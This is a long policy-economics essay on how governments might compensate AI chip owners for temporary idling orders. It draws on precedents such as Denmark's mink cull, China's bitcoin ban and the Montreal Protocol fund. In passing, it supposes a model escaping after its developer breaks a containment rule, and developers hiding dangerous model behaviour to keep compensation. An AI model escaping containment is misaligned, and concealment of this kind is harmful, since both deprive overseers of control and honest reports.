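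- **Future earnings** were the expected profit on each year's pelts from 2022 to 2030, converted to 2021 values.
- **Residual value** was what the sheds and cages would still have been worth in 2030, also in 2021 values.
- **The lost 2020 crop** was the price of the pelts the farmer would have sold in 2021, less saved costs such as feed.

The expected pelt price was the average for 2010 to 2019, excluding the best and worst years. That is reasonable for a commodity whose price rises and falls in cycles, but it would badly overpay chip owners, because chip rents tend to fall as newer models arrive. A nine-year forecast would also run well past a chip's useful life.

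A farmer who went dormant received the fixed costs of the closure, including necessary maintenance, and compensation for culled breeding animals if the state had not already paid it. Dormant farmers received nothing for future earnings. The ban was due to last until the end of 2021, and the parties could extend dormancy by at most one year. Dormant farmers could later take the closure payment instead, minus the fixed costs already paid.

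The finance ministry's cost table, *Økonomitabel* (Finansministeriet, 2021), assumed that only 1 percent of farmers would choose dormancy. Low uptake was likely because farmers who closed instead received compensation for nine years of earnings without risking another outbreak. According to Ipsen's *Minkavl i Danmark forbydes* (2026), seven mink farms remained by October 2026, and they must close by August 2029 under an EU ban.

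A government that offered chip owners the same choice would probably get the same result. In the earlier example, a 12-month order reduces what a site's chips can still earn from $2,800 million to $1,450 million. If the state paid the $350 million in cash fixed costs for the idle year, staying dormant would be worth $1,800 million to the owner, so nearly every owner would prefer a buyback at $2,800 million. The two options are equal only if the state pays the full lost profit of $1,350 million. A temporary pause could therefore permanently remove most of a country's AI compute without anyone deciding that it should.

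### Why the mink bill grew

The original estimate was DKK 15.6 billion to 18.8 billion. A table that Denmark's food ministry gave parliament shows where the extra money went (Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri, *Spørgsmål nr. 1091 (Alm. del)*, 2025).

| DKK billion | January 2021 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closure payments to farmers | 8.9 | 13.3 |
| Closure payments to linked businesses | 3.0–4.0 | 4.0 |
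| Demolition | 1.5–2.7 | 4.3 |
| Valuing the claims | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Other compensation and administration | 2.1–3.1 | 5.8 |
| **Total** | **15.6–18.8** | **29.0** |

An estimate from early 2026 put the total at DKK 29.1 billion, or about €3.9 billion, according to B.T.'s *Sidste minkavlere må vente til 2028 for at få erstatningssag afgjort* (2026).

The cost of valuing claims grew fastest, to 16 times the first estimate. In a letter to parliament, Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri (2025) said this was mainly because the compensation rules were far more detailed than those for ordinary expropriations. Assessors had to work out each farm's pelt quality, labor, equipment and costs, and officials expected 75 percent of cases to go to a second panel. The ministry also offered a simplified procedure, which was used in about half of the first 201 decisions, and later extended the deadline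 for choosing it.

Valuation rules could also lower compensation by large amounts. Farmers who had kept no mink in 2020 could claim only the market value of their empty sheds and equipment. The ministry first estimated this value at DKK 1.3 billion based on physical condition alone, then lowered it to DKK 0.2 billion after accounting for how little demand there had been for such equipment in November 2020. Chips in storage on the day of an idling order would raise the same issue, because their value depends much more on demand than on their condition.

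The agreement also covered feed suppliers, pelt processors and auction houses. They generally had to show that more than half their revenue came from trade with Danish mink farmers and that they could not easily switch to other work. Landlords and specialist computing companies could meet a similar test, but a large cloud company with many other services could not.

In October 2026, almost six years after Denmark's mink cull, only 43 percent of the mink businesses had received their final closure compensation, and nearly 700 were still waiting (Ipsen 2026, *Kun 43 procent af minkvirksomhederne har fået endelig nedlukningserstatning*). The last decisions are due in the third quarter of 2028. One cause of the latest delay is that the European Commission's approval of the payments expires on April 1, 2027, and Denmark cannot extend it. Officials have therefore moved staff from calculating final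 amounts to deciding, before that date, who qualifies.

Denmark planned advance payments to ease the wait for compensation. Many farmers needed them, because the industry owed its creditors about DKK 8.5 billion, and much of the compensation would go straight to banks and suppliers. A special unit also helped farmers negotiate with their lenders if compensation would still leave them insolvent. Heavily indebted chip owners might need similar help, although their lenders are large investors who could negotiate for themselves.

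### Checking claims for idled chips

Claims for compute would be much easier to verify than pandemic claims. At 100 megawatts per site, the 20 gigawatts assumed for the United States would be about 200 sites, while Bavaria alone received 445,000 applications. A fraudulent applicant could not invent a 100-megawatt data center, and power meter records would show whether a real one was running before the order. Many owners already have audited accounts. Having few claimants does not guarantee a quick process, though, since Denmark had only around 1,200 mink businesses and still needed almost eight years.

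Setting the amount would be harder. Company-wide accounts usually do not show what one site earns. A company that runs its own models on its own chips has no outside customer to establish a rent, and one that rents chips to a business partner could agree on an inflated price shortly before an order. Meters cannot show what a fair rent would be or whether a price was inflated. A fixed rate per chip-hour would prevent much of this manipulation and spare officials the farm-by-farm calculations that slowed Denmark down.

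Each error would also cost far more. The average Bavarian application led to a payment of about €27,000, while the example data center would lose $1,350 million. If the United States compensated lost profit for all 20 gigawatts and overpaid by 5 percent, the excess would be $13.5 billion, roughly Bavaria's total payout. A thorough audit of each of the 200 sites, at $5 million per site, would cost $1 billion, less than 0.4 percent of the $270 billion in payments.

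Officials could start paying before those audits are finished. As under LEAG's coal contract, they could pay cash fixed costs first, about $29 million a month for the example site, and settle the rest later. Since the order would last a year or more, they could deduct an early overpayment from the next month's installment. Germany's closures were too short for that, so its officials had to recover money from firms that had already spent it. The last installment should wait for the final audit, because the state could recover little from a chip owner that goes bankrupt after the order ends.

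## How expected payment changes what owners build

An owner that expects compensation for an idling order has less to lose from one, so it may build data centers that would otherwise not be worth the risk. Economists call this moral hazard. If the government then issued an order, it would have more chips to switch off and more compensation to pay.

### A site worth building only with a refund

Suppose a data center costs 100 to build. It returns 120 if no order comes and nothing if one does, and investors put the chance of an order at 25 percent. Without compensation, the expected return is 0.75 × 120 = 90, so nobody builds it. If the government refunds the full cost after an order, the expected return rises to 90 + 0.25 × 100 = 115, and investors build it. The owner expects to gain 15 and taxpayers expect to lose 25, so the country has an expected net loss of 10, before counting any danger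 from the chips.

A refund of 40 percent would bring the expected return to exactly 100, and anything higher makes the site worth building. This threshold rises with the chance of an order:

| Chance of an order | Expected return without payment | Refund above which building pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 108 | none needed |
| 20% | 96 | 20% |
| 25% | 90 | 40% |
| 50% | 60 | 80% |
| 90% | 12 | 98% |

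With a full refund, the site is worth building for the owner at any of these odds, because the owner either makes 20 or gets its money back. The waste is greatest when an order is nearly certain.

Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, showed that full compensation is inefficient, and no compensation efficient, when the state's decision to take land doesn't depend on how owners use it. A survey by Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Regulatory Takings*, gives a simple version of the model. An owner spends x on a property worth V(x), and each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. If p is the chance of losing the property, the efficient amount of spending satisfies

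(1 − p) V′(x) = 1,

where V′(x) is the value that the last dollar adds. At p = 25 percent, the owner should stop when another dollar adds only $1.33. If the state pays V(x) after a taking, the owner receives the full value either way and keeps spending until another dollar adds only $1.00. Every dollar spent between those two points is a bad investment for society.

The same model shows that compensation does no harm if the sum is fixed regardless of spending. Zero is one such sum, which is why economists often remember the result as an argument for paying nothing. But a payment based only on the chips an owner had on some past date would be just as efficient.

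Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, extends the argument to government policy in general. He argues that uncertainty about future laws is much like other business uncertainty, and that markets usually balance risk against incentives better than government relief does. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compares such relief to government coverage of flood damage. A private insurer charges more for a bigger building on a flood plain, so the owner takes the risk into account. If the government promises to cover half of any flood damage, the owner and the insurer both ignore that half, and the owner builds too much.

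A government could copy the insurer and charge a premium. In the example, a fair premium for the full refund is 25, due whether or not an order comes. This reduces the expected return from 115 to 90, so the site again isn't worth building. In a related result, Miceli (2007) finds in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* that the compensation rule doesn't affect investment, because owners also pay the taxes that fund compensation. At a 25 percent chance of a taking, an extra dollar of property value raises the owner's expected compensation and tax bill by 25 cents each. This would hold for AI compute only if a levy on the chips funded the payments. If ordinary taxpayers funded them, owners would still have a reason to overbuild.

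Kaplow also argues that large companies with many shareholders hardly need the state to insure them, because each shareholder has other investments. This argument fits the biggest cloud companies better than a specialist firm that bought its chips on credit. Even for the biggest companies, it's only partly convincing, because an order that idled all AI compute would lower the value of a large part of the stock market on the same day.

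### What unpaid owners and governments might do

Blume and colleagues allowed for an exception if officials suffer from "fiscal illusion", meaning that they count only the costs that appear in the public budget. An order that cost US owners $270 billion in lost profit would then look free to officials, who might issue it too readily. There is a little evidence that having to pay compensation restrains governments. Kaplow cites a 1979 study by Cordes and Weisbrod finding that federal highway money tended to shift toward states with lower compensation requirements.

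Kaplow finds the fiscal illusion argument, that governments overlook costs they don't pay, incomplete. Governments don't collect the benefits of their policies either, so they could also act too little. Small groups with a lot to lose also tend to lobby effectively, and AI compute has a few very rich owners, so officials are unlikely to overlook the cost of a first order. Renewals seem a bigger risk, because once the chips are off, keeping them off for another six months costs nothing to a government that doesn't pay compensation. If it had to pay owners every month, it would at least have to reconsider the order.

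Owners who expect no payment may also act early to escape the restriction. American timberland owners can lose the right to cut their trees if a protected woodpecker moves in. Miceli and Segerson report a 2003 study in which Lueck and Michael found that owners near existing woodpecker colonies were more likely to harvest early, which destroyed habitat the law was meant to protect.

An AI developer could face the same choice over a large training run. Suppose that starting now brings in 100, and that waiting a year for better safety methods brings in 120, or nothing if an order comes first. With a 25 percent chance of an order, waiting brings in 90 on average, so the developer starts now. If it expected more than 40 in compensation after an order, it would wait. The numbers are the same as for the data center, but here the payment discourages the risky choice of starting now.

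Owners can also try to discourage a shutdown through what they build. Miceli and Segerson (1998) explain in their encyclopedia entry *Takings* that if governments avoid taking valuable property, uncompensated owners will overinvest to protect themselves. A cloud company might put hospital records and AI training in the same building so that officials would hesitate to cut the power. Blume and colleagues found that neither full nor zero compensation is generally efficient once owners can influence the decision in this way.

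### Paying only for unjustified orders

Miceli and Segerson proposed a rule in 1994 that is meant to restrain both the government and owners. The government pays the owner's full loss if the benefit of its order is smaller than the value of the property at the efficient level of investment. Otherwise, it pays nothing. A government that wants to avoid paying will then issue only orders whose benefit is at least that value. Owners who expect only such orders expect no compensation, so they don't overbuild. If everyone behaves as the model predicts, the government never pays compensation.

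For AI, the difficulty is measuring the benefit. A 12-month order that cost US owners $270 billion would break even if it reduced the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 0.27 percentage points. A judge would have to decide whether the real reduction was closer to 0.1 points or 1 point, and experts disagree by far more than that. Kaplow raises a more general objection: anyone who could identify bad policies reliably should use that knowledge to stop them, rather than to award money afterwards. (Kaplow does accept that the threat of having to pay might itself improve policy.)

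The two economists also offer a mirror-image rule, which pays owners only if their investment was efficient when they made it. At a 25 percent chance of an order, a site that costs 100 and would return 140 without one has an expected return of 105. It was worth building, so its owner would get full compensation. The owner of the site returning 120 would get nothing and so would not build it. Courts make comparable judgments when deciding whether someone took reasonable care to prevent an accident. But here they would need to determine how likely an order had seemed years earlier, which would be hard to prove.

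### Buybacks that owners see coming

Research on fishing suggests that owners may respond to payments the government never promised. Buybacks of fishing capacity often disappoint because the capacity later returns. In *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005) found in a model that if fishers come to anticipate buybacks, the payments generally harm both the fishery's economic performance and its fish stocks.

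The model depends on fishing vessels often having few other uses, so a buyer has to consider what a vessel will be worth if the fishery becomes overcrowded. Suppose a vessel costs 100 and will earn only 80 before that happens. Nobody would buy it without hope of a buyback. If buyers expect the government to pay 30 for it later, the vessel returns 110, and the fleet grows. The expected buyback works like a subsidy for buying vessels today, and the larger fleet depletes the fish faster.

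The government would do better to announce that it will never buy vessels back, but fishers have reason to doubt that promise, because a buyback may be the best policy available once the fleet is too large. Economists call this a time-consistency problem. In a follow-up paper, *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, Clark, Munro and colleagues examined whether individual catch quotas would solve it. They concluded that quotas could not be relied on to solve it fully and that governments might have to combine them with taxes.

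AI chips have more uses than trawlers, but an order covering every large site would leave chip owners in much the same position as trawler owners. A government might say for years that it will pay nothing, then find after the order that several chip owners and their lenders are close to failing. Investors know that Denmark promised its mink farmers full compensation before settling whether the law required it. A credible scheme with modest payments might therefore cause less overbuilding than a no-payment policy that investors don't believe.

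### When a developer helps bring on the order

One AI developer's carelessness could cause the government to order a closure, a hazard that was mostly absent from the coal and fishing schemes. Suppose the developer owns the example data center, which would lose $1,350 million in a 12-month closure. Skipping some safety tests would save it $30 million but raise the chance of an order from 5 to 15 percent. Without compensation, the extra risk costs the developer $135 million on average, so it runs the tests. With full compensation, the extra risk costs it nothing, so it saves $30 million by skipping them.

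The problem gets worse if rents fall and the formula still uses last year's figures. An owner paid $1,350 million for a closure that cost it $800 million would gain from the order and might not try very hard to prevent it.

An obvious response is to reduce compensation for owners at fault. Miceli and Segerson describe a similar idea by the economist Robert Innes, "negligence compensation", for landowners whose choices affect their land's value to the public, for example as wildlife habitat. Owners receive compensation only if they made those choices efficiently. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be taking every precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

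Canceling payment for a developer's own chips would work best after a clear incident, such as one in which the developer broke a written containment rule and its model then escaped and caused the order. In the example, cancellation would restore the developer's incentive to run the tests. The developer would still take far too little care from society's point of view, because a 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of an order costs US owners as a group about $27 billion on average, and the developer bears only $135 million of that. Making the developer liable for the rest would help in principle, but few companies could pay a judgment of that size.

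A fault rule is harder to apply when the developer rents its chips, because the developer may have no compensation to lose. The chip owner has compensation to lose, but it usually can't see what its customers are training. It would be fair to reduce the owner's payment only for failures within its control, such as skipping a required check on a customer's identity.

Sometimes nobody would be at fault, because the government was responding to the general progress of AI. Kaplow's work suggests a distinction between products that were dangerous before regulators found out and products that became a problem only because circumstances changed. Charging makers of the first kind, even for past harm, gives the right incentives, because they will expect the charge and investigate the risk earlier. For the second kind, such charges would discourage investment that was harmless when companies made it.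 AI chips are arguably closer to the second kind, since the same chip can run a harmless model one year and a dangerous one the next.

A badly designed fault rule could also encourage concealment. Suppose a developer discovers dangerous behavior in its model, and reporting it would raise the chance of an order from 10 to 60 percent. If the incident cancels its compensation, reporting costs the developer $675 million on average. If prompt reporting preserves the payment, reporting costs it nothing. The largest reductions in compensation should therefore be for hiding a problem or breaking a specific rule, not for having an incident. Lenders might then help enforce the rules, because a borrower that broke them could lose the compensation meant to repay its loans.

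### Cut-off dates

A cut-off date limits payment to chips bought before it. In the first example, an investor considering whether to build after the date expects 90 again and decides not to. Earlier buyers can still receive compensation, but they can no longer increase it by building more.

The cutoff date for compensation has to be in the past when the government announces it. If Congress said in January that chips bought after June would not qualify, companies would rush to buy in the spring. A bill could instead use the day it was introduced, much as Germany's constitutional court did not protect nuclear investments made on or after the day of the moratorium notice.

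Officials also have to decide when a chip counts as purchased, since months can pass between ordering it, paying for it and switching it on. A similar question arises under the vested-rights rule in American zoning law. According to Miceli and Segerson, a developer generally needs to have invested substantially in reliance on a valid permit, and must not have rushed to beat the new rules. A nonrefundable payment would be a reasonable test for chips, because a company can place a cancellable order at almost no cost.

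The right to compensation should pass to the buyer when a chip is sold. If that compensation is full, the chip can sell without a discount for the threat of an order. Otherwise the earlier owner bears the loss through a lower price, as when the example site's price fell before the order. The legal scholar Frank Michelman compared compensating someone who bought at such a discount to refunding the price of a losing lottery ticket, but the comparison leaves out the earlier owner's loss.

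Some governments might prefer to exempt older chips from the order, a practice known as grandfathering. Kaplow points out that this lets the harmful activity continue and can leave existing producers better off, because the ban protects them from new competitors. Switching old chips off and compensating their owners avoids both problems.

The main weakness of a cut-off date is that unprotected chips accumulate quickly. If the United States started with 20 gigawatts of AI compute and added 15 in the next year, 43 percent of the total would not qualify for compensation by the end of that year. Excluding those chips would save a great deal of money if the government kept its word. But so many owners would fail at once that the government would be under strong pressure to pay them anyway, and investors would expect that. If lenders believed the cut-off would hold, they would charge more for loans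 on newer chips.

### Partial payment and cost caps

Partial payment reduces overbuilding but does not eliminate it. The table covers a site that costs 100 and faces a 25 percent chance of an order. It shows how much the site must return, if no order is issued, to be worth building.

| Share of cost refunded | Return needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 133 |
| 25% | 125 |
| 50% | 117 |
| 75% | 108 |
| 100% | 100 |

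Without compensation, investors build only sites that return more than 133, which is the efficient result. With a 50 percent refund, they also build sites that return between 117 and 133. William Fischel and Perry Shapiro found in 1989 that if payment must be proportional to the property's value, partial payment best balances the risks of overbuilding and overregulation. Miceli and Segerson call this second-best because their own conditional rules can in theory prevent both.

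Under a temporary order, the example data center's cash fixed costs are $350 million, or 26 percent of its lost profit. Paying only those costs, with interest set at a standard rate, would roughly cover the year's bills and leave most of the risk with the owner.

A depreciated-cost cap limits the payment to what the owner spent on its equipment, less an allowance for age. This prevents owners from claiming the profits they hoped to make in a boom, but it doesn't prevent overbuilding. In the first example, the site was worth building because the owner expected a refund of its cost. The cap also gives owners a reason to overstate their costs, for instance by buying chips from a sister company at a high price. Officials could avoid this by setting a standard cost for each type of chip.

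In Miceli and Segerson's analysis, a better cap is the value the property would have had if the owner had invested efficiently. The payment then stops growing once the owner has built as much as the risk justified, although courts may struggle to calculate that level. Capping each owner's claim at its computing capacity on the cut-off date would be a rough substitute that officials could check.

### Payment only for registered chips

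A government could also pay only for chips that the owner registered before the order. This helps most with small clusters, which are easier to hide. Suppose a small cluster could earn 100 in secret during an order, with a 50 percent chance of discovery. If inspectors find it, the owner earns nothing and pays a fine of 50. Hiding is then worth 50 − 25 = 25 on average, so a payment of 30 would make it better for the owner to register and comply, even though it covers less than a third of the 100 in lost earnings.

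Owners will register their machines only if they trust the promise of payment, because officials can also use the register to find which machines to switch off. Miceli and Segerson note a similar problem in conservation, where uncompensated landowners have no reason to help regulators find out what lives on their land. A right to payment written into law would reassure chip owners more than a ministerial statement.

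Registration alone doesn't discourage overbuilding, since an owner can register new chips as easily as old ones. An annual fee would help. If the fee reflected the chance of an order and the size of the promised payment, it would work like the insurance premium described earlier. To set such a fee, the government would have to publish an estimate of how likely it was to idle its own AI industry, which might be politically awkward. A flat fee for each unit of computing power would reflect the expected payment less accurately but be easier to defend.

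### Standby contracts and the Texas grid

Under a standby contract, the owner agrees in advance to switch off on request for a fixed price. The economist Robert Cooter proposed a similar arrangement for land, in which the government buys an option to take a property at a price set beforehand. Later spending doesn't raise that price, so the owner has no reason to overbuild. Lenders would also know what to expect if an order came.

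Texas already pays some computing sites to switch off, though for hours rather than years. Its grid operator, ERCOT, pays large electricity users to be ready to cut their use when power is short. Users with long-term power contracts can also shut down and sell their electricity back at the market price, which can rise enormously in a heat wave.

Riot Platforms, which mines bitcoin in Texas, reported in its August 2023 production update that it earned $24.2 million in credits for power it gave up and $7.4 million from ERCOT's programs. The 333 bitcoin it mined that month were worth about $9 million. Its annual report for 2023 shows $71.2 million in power credits, compared with $189 million in mining revenue.

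These payments would rarely persuade owners of AI chips to shut them down. The example data center earns about $1,700 for each megawatt-hour its servers can use, far more than Bitcoin machines earn from the same power. Wholesale power in Texas usually costs less than $100 per megawatt-hour and is capped at $5,000, so in most years there would be only a few hours when selling the electricity earned more than running the chips. A government that wanted AI sites on standby for a year-long closure would have to fund nearly all of the cost from its own budget.

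Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, treats new sites more strictly. Users of 75 megawatts or more that connect after December 31, 2025 must generally accept being cut off during a grid emergency, when the grid operator, ERCOT, would otherwise have to black out homes. The law doesn't provide compensation for these cuts. It separately directs ERCOT to buy voluntary reductions from large users through competitive bidding, with at least a day's notice.

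A government could likewise pay existing AI sites under standby contracts and require new ones to accept unpaid idling as a condition of their license or power connection. Investors in new sites would know the terms before spending anything, although an American court might not uphold a waiver of compensation. The contract would have to cover the chips as well as the grid connection, because a Texas data center can start its own generators when it is cut off from the grid. Doing so helps the grid but would defeat an idling order.

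Standby fees can encourage overbuilding too. In the first example, a fee of 10 for standing ready would raise the expected return from 90 to 100, so the site would break even without a refund. The government should therefore offer paid contracts only for a fixed amount of existing capacity. It should also keep them short, because few people can predict how much AI compute a country will want to be able to switch off five years from now, and Kaplow warns that long contracts let one government bind the next.

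## Sharing the cost between countries

If one country idles its AI compute and pays the owners, much of the work may move abroad. The best evidence comes from bitcoin mining, in which computers compete to solve puzzles and the winner earns new coins. Like AI, it needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity, and the machines can be almost anywhere. China, which then had more bitcoin mining than any other country, banned it in the spring of 2021.

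### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Researchers at Cambridge estimate each country's share of bitcoin mining from the internet addresses of miners who pool their computing power. China's estimated share was already falling before the ban, from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). It dropped to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22 percent in September. According to *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2022), it is doubtful that anyone could have built so many hidden sites in a month, and more likely that many miners had carried on in secret and made their machines appear to be abroad until they felt safer.

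| Share of world bitcoin mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% | 12% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% | 2% |

The 2026 figures, from the mining services firm Luxor's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), may not be fully comparable with Cambridge's. Other estimates for China are higher, including one of 15 to 20 percent from the data firm CryptoQuant, reported in Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025). Hidden mining has grown in absolute terms. By these estimates, China's miners had nearly four times as much computing power in mid-2026 as in September 2021, partly because newer machines are faster.

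Chinese owners apparently received no compensation. Caixin's *The Fall of China's Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021) describes a Sichuan site whose 80,000 machines had been expected to earn more than 90 million yuan ($14 million) in the six months when hydropower is cheapest. It shut down the day after the province ordered 26 projects to close. The article mentions no payment to anyone. The owner had already sent teams to scout locations in North America and Kazakhstan, and the owner's company had bought a Canadian oilfield that could power new mines. Chinese courts later treated mining contracts as void, so owners could not recover lost income from their business partners either.

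*The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) measures how much of the effect of China's ban on cryptocurrency mining was offset by other countries. It compares electricity use in places with and without large mines, before and after the ban. In its combined estimate for China and the United States, monthly use fell by 1,692 gigawatt-hours in each of four Chinese provinces and rose by 419 in each of five American states. Leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places that still allow it, was therefore (5 × 419) ÷ (4 × 1,692), or 31 percent. For electricity from fossil fuels, it was 37 percent. Customs data also support the conclusion that mining moved abroad, since China's exports of mining equipment to other mining countries rose 30 percent relative to similar products.

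Leakage of the mining itself was probably larger than the combined estimate, which leaves out Kazakhstan and every other country. The estimate also measures electricity, whereas an AI treaty would aim to limit computing. The world's total bitcoin computing power fell sharply in June 2021 but had almost fully recovered by December, although some of that recovery came from new machines that owners would have bought anyway.

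AI data centers are harder to move than bitcoin mines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new site takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates, so few owners could build a replacement abroad during a 12-month order. But George and colleagues point out that cloud companies can send work to data centers in other countries, and an owner could ship idle chips to any building with spare power.

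If the United States idled 20 gigawatts at a cost of $270 billion in lost profit, and a third of the work moved abroad, the cost per gigawatt of real reduction would rise from $13.5 billion to about $20 billion. Compensation could reduce this leakage if owners had to keep their chips where inspectors could see them. Customers could still rent chips in other countries, and only an agreement with those countries could prevent that.

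### Paying factories to stop making ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful example of countries paying others to stop an industry. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators. Developing countries objected that they had done little to cause the problem, and China and India stayed out at first. Both joined after the treaty's members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries pay the costs of phasing out the chemicals.

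The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays a developing country's "agreed incremental costs", which are the extra costs of complying with the treaty, minus any savings. Kelly (2004) explains in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* that an executive committee of seven developed and seven developing countries runs the Fund. Eligible costs include those of converting a factory, retiring it early, or leaving it idle because of the treaty. If a factory spent $10 million on new equipment and then saved $3 million on materials, its incremental cost would be $7 million.

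In 1999 the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to end CFC production over about a decade. India's grant was $82 million, according to Indian Express' *India gets $82 m grant to help phase out use of CFCs* (2000). Before these agreements, auditors examined the factories' capacity, past output and costs, and negotiators settled on a total for the country. Each government had to meet annual production limits, and the Fund paid in stages. In later agreements on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced many CFCs, the Fund also required an enforceable system of licenses and quotas before it would release money.

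China's program to eliminate several groups of chemicals received $440 million in grants, according to the World Bank (2014), which managed it. Companies bid for the money each year, and contracts went to those that asked for the least per kilogram of chemicals eliminated. Inspectors checked that the companies had dismantled their old equipment. China closed its last six CFC factories in July 2007, two and a half years early.

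A later agreement offers China up to $385 million to stop producing HCFCs for industrial uses by 2030. It also covers unused surplus capacity, and it bars factories that take the money from switching to making HCFCs as raw material for other chemicals, a use the treaty does not limit (IISD 2013). An AI treaty would need a similar rule for any use of chips that it left unrestricted.

Closing the known factories did not end all production. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A study the following year traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after China cracked down. Air samples exposed the cheating, but an illegal AI cluster releases nothing a distant monitoring station could detect.

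The incremental-cost rule kept the Fund's bills low. A separate UN carbon market gave factories credits for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms when they make a common refrigerant. The legal scholar Michael Wara estimated in 2007 that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for work that cost less than €100 million, because the market based the price on the value of the emissions avoided. Basing payments for idle chips on the catastrophe they might cause would repeat that mistake at far greater expense.

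The Fund's success may not carry over to AI, mainly because the sums are so much larger. China could receive at most $385 million for ending its HCFC production, while a 12-month order would cost American owners about 700 times as much in lost profit. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes, but owners of idled data centers would have nothing else to sell from them.

### Closing Soviet-designed reactors in the European Union

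To join the European Union, Lithuania had to agree to close its Ignalina nuclear plant, whose two reactors were of the same basic type as Chernobyl's. One closed at the end of 2004 and the other at the end of 2009. Bulgaria and Slovakia accepted similar terms for six older reactors between them.

Lithuania's EU accession treaty recognized that the cost of closing the Ignalina nuclear plant was out of proportion to the size of the country's economy. The EU agreed to help dismantle the plant and to support replacement power, energy efficiency and the surrounding region. It did not pay for lost electricity sales, although the plant produced about 70 percent of Lithuania's power in its last year. After it closed, the country had to import most of its electricity.

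The EU promised Lithuania €285 million for 2004 to 2006 to help close its nuclear reactors. By 2020 this support had reached about €1.8 billion, and the EU set aside another €552 million for 2021 to 2027. EU money can cover up to 86 percent of the current program's cost. The closure was easy to verify because the shutdown was visible across the whole grid, and the reactors could not restart once dismantling began.

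The European Court of Auditors reported in 2016 that the dismantling of nuclear reactors was running late, that Lithuania was still about €1.6 billion short, and that the special funding gave countries too little reason to finish quickly and cheaply. A compute treaty that reimbursed whatever a government spent could also give it too little reason to limit costs, a problem that a fixed payment per idle chip would avoid.

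Lithuania closed its two nuclear reactors largely because it wanted to join the EU. In 2008, 89 percent of referendum voters supported keeping the second one open, but turnout fell just short of the required half, and the government closed it on schedule. Countries with AI compute may want nothing comparable from each other, so an AI treaty would probably have to cover more of the loss.

### Fuel oil for North Korea's frozen reactors

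The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze a small working reactor, which could make plutonium for weapons, and two larger ones under construction. In return it would receive two modern reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first of these was finished. This is the closest of these precedents to an idling order, because the frozen equipment stayed in place and could be restarted.

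The oil was meant to replace the energy North Korea gave up. Burned in an ordinary power plant, 500,000 tons would generate about 2 terawatt-hours of electricity, close to the yearly output of all three reactors running most of the time. But the only working reactor accounted for just 5 of the 255 megawatts planned, so the oil mostly compensated North Korea for power it had never produced. The bargain was still reasonable because the larger reactors could have made much more plutonium. A country with half-built AI data centers would also want compensation based on planned capacity.

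The United States spent roughly $400 million on the oil over eight years. South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the $4.6 billion budget for the new reactors. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency stayed at the main site and monitored the frozen equipment with seals and cameras.

The freeze held at those sites until 2002. American officials then accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and restarted its reactor within months. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the partners never finished the new reactors.

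Each side had complaints before the collapse. The oil often came late, partly because Congress was reluctant to pay for it, and the reactors fell years behind schedule. Countries that sign a treaty on AI compute should therefore set the money aside in advance. The freeze also shows the weakness of inspecting only declared sites, since North Korea could continue its nuclear work elsewhere.

### Ecuador's appeal for Yasuní

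In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park if other countries paid $3.6 billion, half of what Ecuador expected to earn from it. Donors would pay into a trust fund run by the United Nations, and Ecuador would issue certificates promising refunds if it drilled.

By August 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, less than 0.4 percent of its target. Correa blamed the world and abandoned the plan, and drilling began in 2016. Donors had reason to hesitate, because the government kept preparing to drill while it appealed for money. Germany's development minister also worried about setting a precedent for paying countries not to extract oil. Contributions were voluntary, so each donor could hope that others would pay instead.

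(Ecuadorians voted in 2023 to stop drilling there anyway, without foreign compensation.)

A voluntary fund for idled compute would probably attract too little money for the same reason. Members of the Multilateral Fund, by contrast, negotiate a budget every three years and divide it using a scale based on the one for UN dues, so each government knows what the others expect it to pay. Their contributions are still voluntary in one sense, since some countries have fallen behind without much penalty.

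### Dividing the bill

Countries could share the cost in proportion to the compute each one idles or to its national income. Suppose three countries together idle 20 gigawatts for 12 months, and the owners lose $13.5 billion in profit per gigawatt. The total loss is $270 billion. In the table, all sums except income are in billions of dollars.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
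| Compute idled (gigawatts) | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| National income (trillions of dollars) | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Cost if shared by compute | 202.5 | 54 | 13.5 |
| Cost if shared by income | 135 | 90 | 45 |
| Net transfer under the income rule | receives 67.5 | pays 36 | pays 31.5 |

If countries share the cost by compute, each pays for the chips on its own territory, so no transfers are needed. Country A pays 0.68 percent of its income and Country C pays 0.14 percent. If they share the cost by income, every country pays 0.45 percent of its income, but Country C pays more than three times what it would under the compute rule, and most of its money goes to companies in the richest country.

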